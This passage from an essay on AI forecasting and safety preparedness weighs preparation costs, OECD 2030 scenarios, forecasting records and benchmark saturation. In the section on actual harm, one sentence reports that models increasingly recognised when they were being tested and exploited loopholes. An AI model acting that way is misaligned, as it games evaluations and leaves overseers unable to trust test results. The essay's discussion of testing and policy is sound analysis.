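where p is the chance that AI improves enough to cause some harm, L is the size of that harm, e is the share of it that preparation would prevent, and C is the cost of preparing. Suppose L is $100 billion and C is $5 billion. If preparation would prevent half the harm, it is worth paying for whenever p is above 10%. If it would prevent only a tenth, p has to be above 50%.

When e is high, even a large loss of confidence in AI progress shouldn't change the decision to prepare. Someone who put the chance of continued growth at 80% before GPT-5 and 40% afterwards should have gone on preparing. Only near-certainty of a stall would have justified stopping, and one disappointing release was not enough evidence for that. When e is low, expecting rapid progress isn't enough to justify the spending.

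Rapid progress can make safety preparation less effective, because safeguards designed for one generation of models may do little against the next. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that on the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they discuss would not be ready in time to be useful. So the argument is strongest for people who expect progress to be fast, but slow enough for their work to matter.

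Some preparation would be useful even if AI progress stalled. Criminals already use AI for fraud and blackmail, and state-linked groups use it in cyberattacks. They wouldn't stop if models stayed as they were in 2025.

### The evidence dilemma and the scenarios for 2030

Starting early also has a risk. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, but one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

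Believing in a stall seems to solve this dilemma. If the models of 2030 will be much like those of 2025, a government loses little by waiting for evidence, because the evidence will still apply when it arrives. But if AI keeps improving, much of that evidence will describe models that companies have already replaced. Gusev and Bernal Neira make this point about research institutions, which change over years while models improve over months. They argue that institutions should decide now how they would respond to specific future capabilities, instead of designing rules around current models.

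The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 are a way to plan without choosing a single forecast:

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft speed after 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant for structured reasoning and computer work that still can't readily learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
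| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and pursues broad goals on its own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four plausible. Someone who thought a stall as likely as the other three combined would still put p at about 50% in the formula above, at least for harms that slower improvement could also cause.

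In the OECD's stall scenario, gains run into fundamental limits soon after 2025, and AI in 2030 still cannot stay coherent over long, complex tasks. Results from 2026 contradict this. For example, OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours on their Navier–Stokes proof. Progress could still stall in 2027 or 2028, but at a much higher level than the OECD described. A government that had prepared only for the OECD's scenario would be unprepared for AI at that level.

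Bengio and colleagues warn that policymakers can underestimate capabilities that emerge quickly or overreact to technical advances that never become practical. How much weight each mistake deserves depends partly on which one forecasters have made more often.

### Forecasts that were too low

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks over the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and even that pace had surprised Steinhardt. Models also did much better than predicted on MMLU, the test covering many academic subjects.

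Of the four results, only the one for robustness, meaning how well image systems handle pictures that someone has altered to fool them, fell short of the forecast. Forecasters expected 70.4%, and the best system got 66.6%. A single benchmark can't establish a pattern, but it would be bad for safety if systems became capable faster than expected and reliable more slowly.

Forecasters can learn from such a surprise. Steinhardt published his own predictions for the MATH and MMLU benchmarks in July 2022, and a year later both results fell well within his range. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the best score had reached 69.6%, and underestimated it on MMLU.

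The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting other kinds of events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given that outcome an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The same advances raised all four scores, so these were not four independent mistakes.

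The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* shows that participants expected too much progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median prediction was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. On the 38 settled questions, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. This favours Schrittwieser's method of extrapolating time horizons over judging progress by one's impression of the latest model. The support is modest because many of those questions concerned things that change slowly, and an equally simple rule that predicted no change also did well.

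Later panels also underestimated AI. In another Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. In a forecast that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of the benchmark's hardest set of problems.

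*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that by spring 2026, both the experts and the superforecasters on the institute's panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

### Forecasts that were about right or too high

People who already expected rapid progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

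| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

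They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubts that faulty questions explain the shortfall, but the defects OpenAI found make that explanation more likely than it seemed.

The forecasters' largest underestimate on a benchmark was for hacking, one of the abilities that safety measures most need to anticipate. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did. That rating is weaker evidence than a test score, because companies had added safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out that a model would help novices, even though they had not shown that it would. The forecasters did correctly expect OpenAI to raise its ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy.

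The clearest overestimates came from people describing how AI would change the world. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was clearly untrue of the software industry as a whole. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In 2026 the forecasters brought their dates partly forward again.

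Critics could reasonably say that a date pushed back by about three years in less than one year was never much use for planning, but forecasts on their own side have moved further. In the largest recent survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates unreliable, whoever gives them. One analysis of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

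Recent forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on particular tests, and some prominent ones have expected wider changes too soon. The underestimates matter more for safety tests and limits on access, which usually concern a particular ability, such as hacking. How quickly employers adopt AI is a better guide for retraining programmes and unemployment insurance, and enthusiasts have a worse record of predicting it.

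None of this shows who is right about whether AI will endanger humanity, and someone who predicted the mathematics scores perfectly might still be wrong about it. In the 2022 exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

### The evidence of actual harm

The best-documented failure of preparation is that the tests became too easy for the models. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. MMLU was released in 2020 as a hard test of expert knowledge, and GPT-3 scored about 43%. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 86%, close to human experts. In 2026 METR and the UK's AISI both ran short of tasks hard enough for the best models. Testing was also getting harder because models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested and to exploit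 loopholes.

METR and AISI expected AI to keep improving and still fell behind, so a belief in a stall on their part didn't cause the shortage of long tasks. Long tasks are expensive to build because each one means paying skilled people for days of work. If donors or governments gave less money for this work because they thought AI had levelled off, the belief contributed to the shortage. But the saturated tests alone can't confirm that this was their motive.

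The link between the belief and American policy is also weak, because the Trump administration made its main decisions before GPT-5 and gave other reasons for them.

The documented damage to safety groups is that White House officials publicly used GPT-5 to dismiss them. Sacks had already rejected their main warnings, so they had little credibility with him to lose. Losing credibility with undecided officials, donors and possible recruits would be more serious. Establishing that loss would require comparing the groups' grants, applications and resignations before and after August 2025. Even a clear decline in support would be hard to interpret, because the groups had also faced a government that opposed regulation since January 2025.

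Some evidence counts against this case. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, the year GPT-5 was released. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve, so a company that expected no improvement would have had little reason to write one. The frameworks suggest that few of the people building the models believed progress had stalled, but they don't show that the companies prepared well, and most of the commitments are voluntary.

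The belief that AI progress had stalled doesn't seem to have slowed development, since companies kept announcing data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Sarma and colleagues note that pessimistic forecasts may reduce investment and so slow development, which would have given safety researchers more time. If officials became complacent while the companies carried on, the belief reduced safety preparation without providing that extra time.

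### The cost of false alarms

Warnings that come to nothing make people less willing to listen to the next one. Suppose an official thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be well informed or an alarmist. Half of a well-informed forecaster's warnings come true, compared with one in twenty of an alarmist's. After three wrong warnings in a row, the official should put the chance that the forecaster is well informed at only about 13%, yet a well-informed forecaster has a one-in-eight chance of being wrong three times in a row. If someone warns about AI every year, people may therefore stop listening before the warning that matters, even if every warning was reasonable at the time.

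Premature rules also do harm. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can afford and startups can't, barriers to open-source development, and limits on using AI for defence. They also point out that nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. Because the harm from too much regulation is spread over many people and years, it is harder to see, and to blame on anyone, than a disaster that follows too little. The third premise of the argument is therefore easier to believe than it should be. Sarma and colleagues warn that anyone who pushes this reasoning far enough can use a possible catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending.

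Safety groups that publicise short timelines may also speed up AGI development, because forecasts that AGI is close attract money and talent to the companies trying to build it.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier technologies did, and that governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which both men contributed, gives examples such as stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. These measures are useful whether AI improves quickly, slowly or not at all. A government that adopted them would not need to know whether GPT-5 was a disappointment, and a mistaken belief that progress had stalled could do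 it much less harm.

The argument for resilience is a good response to anyone who wants to base policy on a date for AGI. It addresses the lead-time problem less well, because securing a power grid also takes years, and a minister who thinks AI has peaked may see little reason to fund it. Resilience also works better against damage that can be repaired, such as a hospital losing its files in a cyberattack, than against a pandemic, which cannot be undone.

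Sarma and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They would start at once on measures useful on any timeline, such as building technical expertise in government and the capacity to test models. They would delay more costly measures until a trigger is met, such as AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own. This avoids acting on a forecast alone, but the trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the response.

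Suppose a rule must be in force before AI can complete tasks that take a person a month (about 160 working hours), and that legislators need 18 months to write it. They would have to start when the best time horizon is 27 hours if horizons double every seven months, or seven hours if they double every four months. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at almost 12 hours in February 2026, so at the faster pace legislators would already have been late. At the slower pace, they would have been waiting for a horizon longer than METR's tasks could reliably measure. If they drafted the rule in advance and needed only three months to bring it into force, they could wait until the horizon reached about 119 hours at the slower pace or 95 at the faster one. Those figures are close enough that legislators would hardly need to know which pace was right, though someone would still have to build tests that long.
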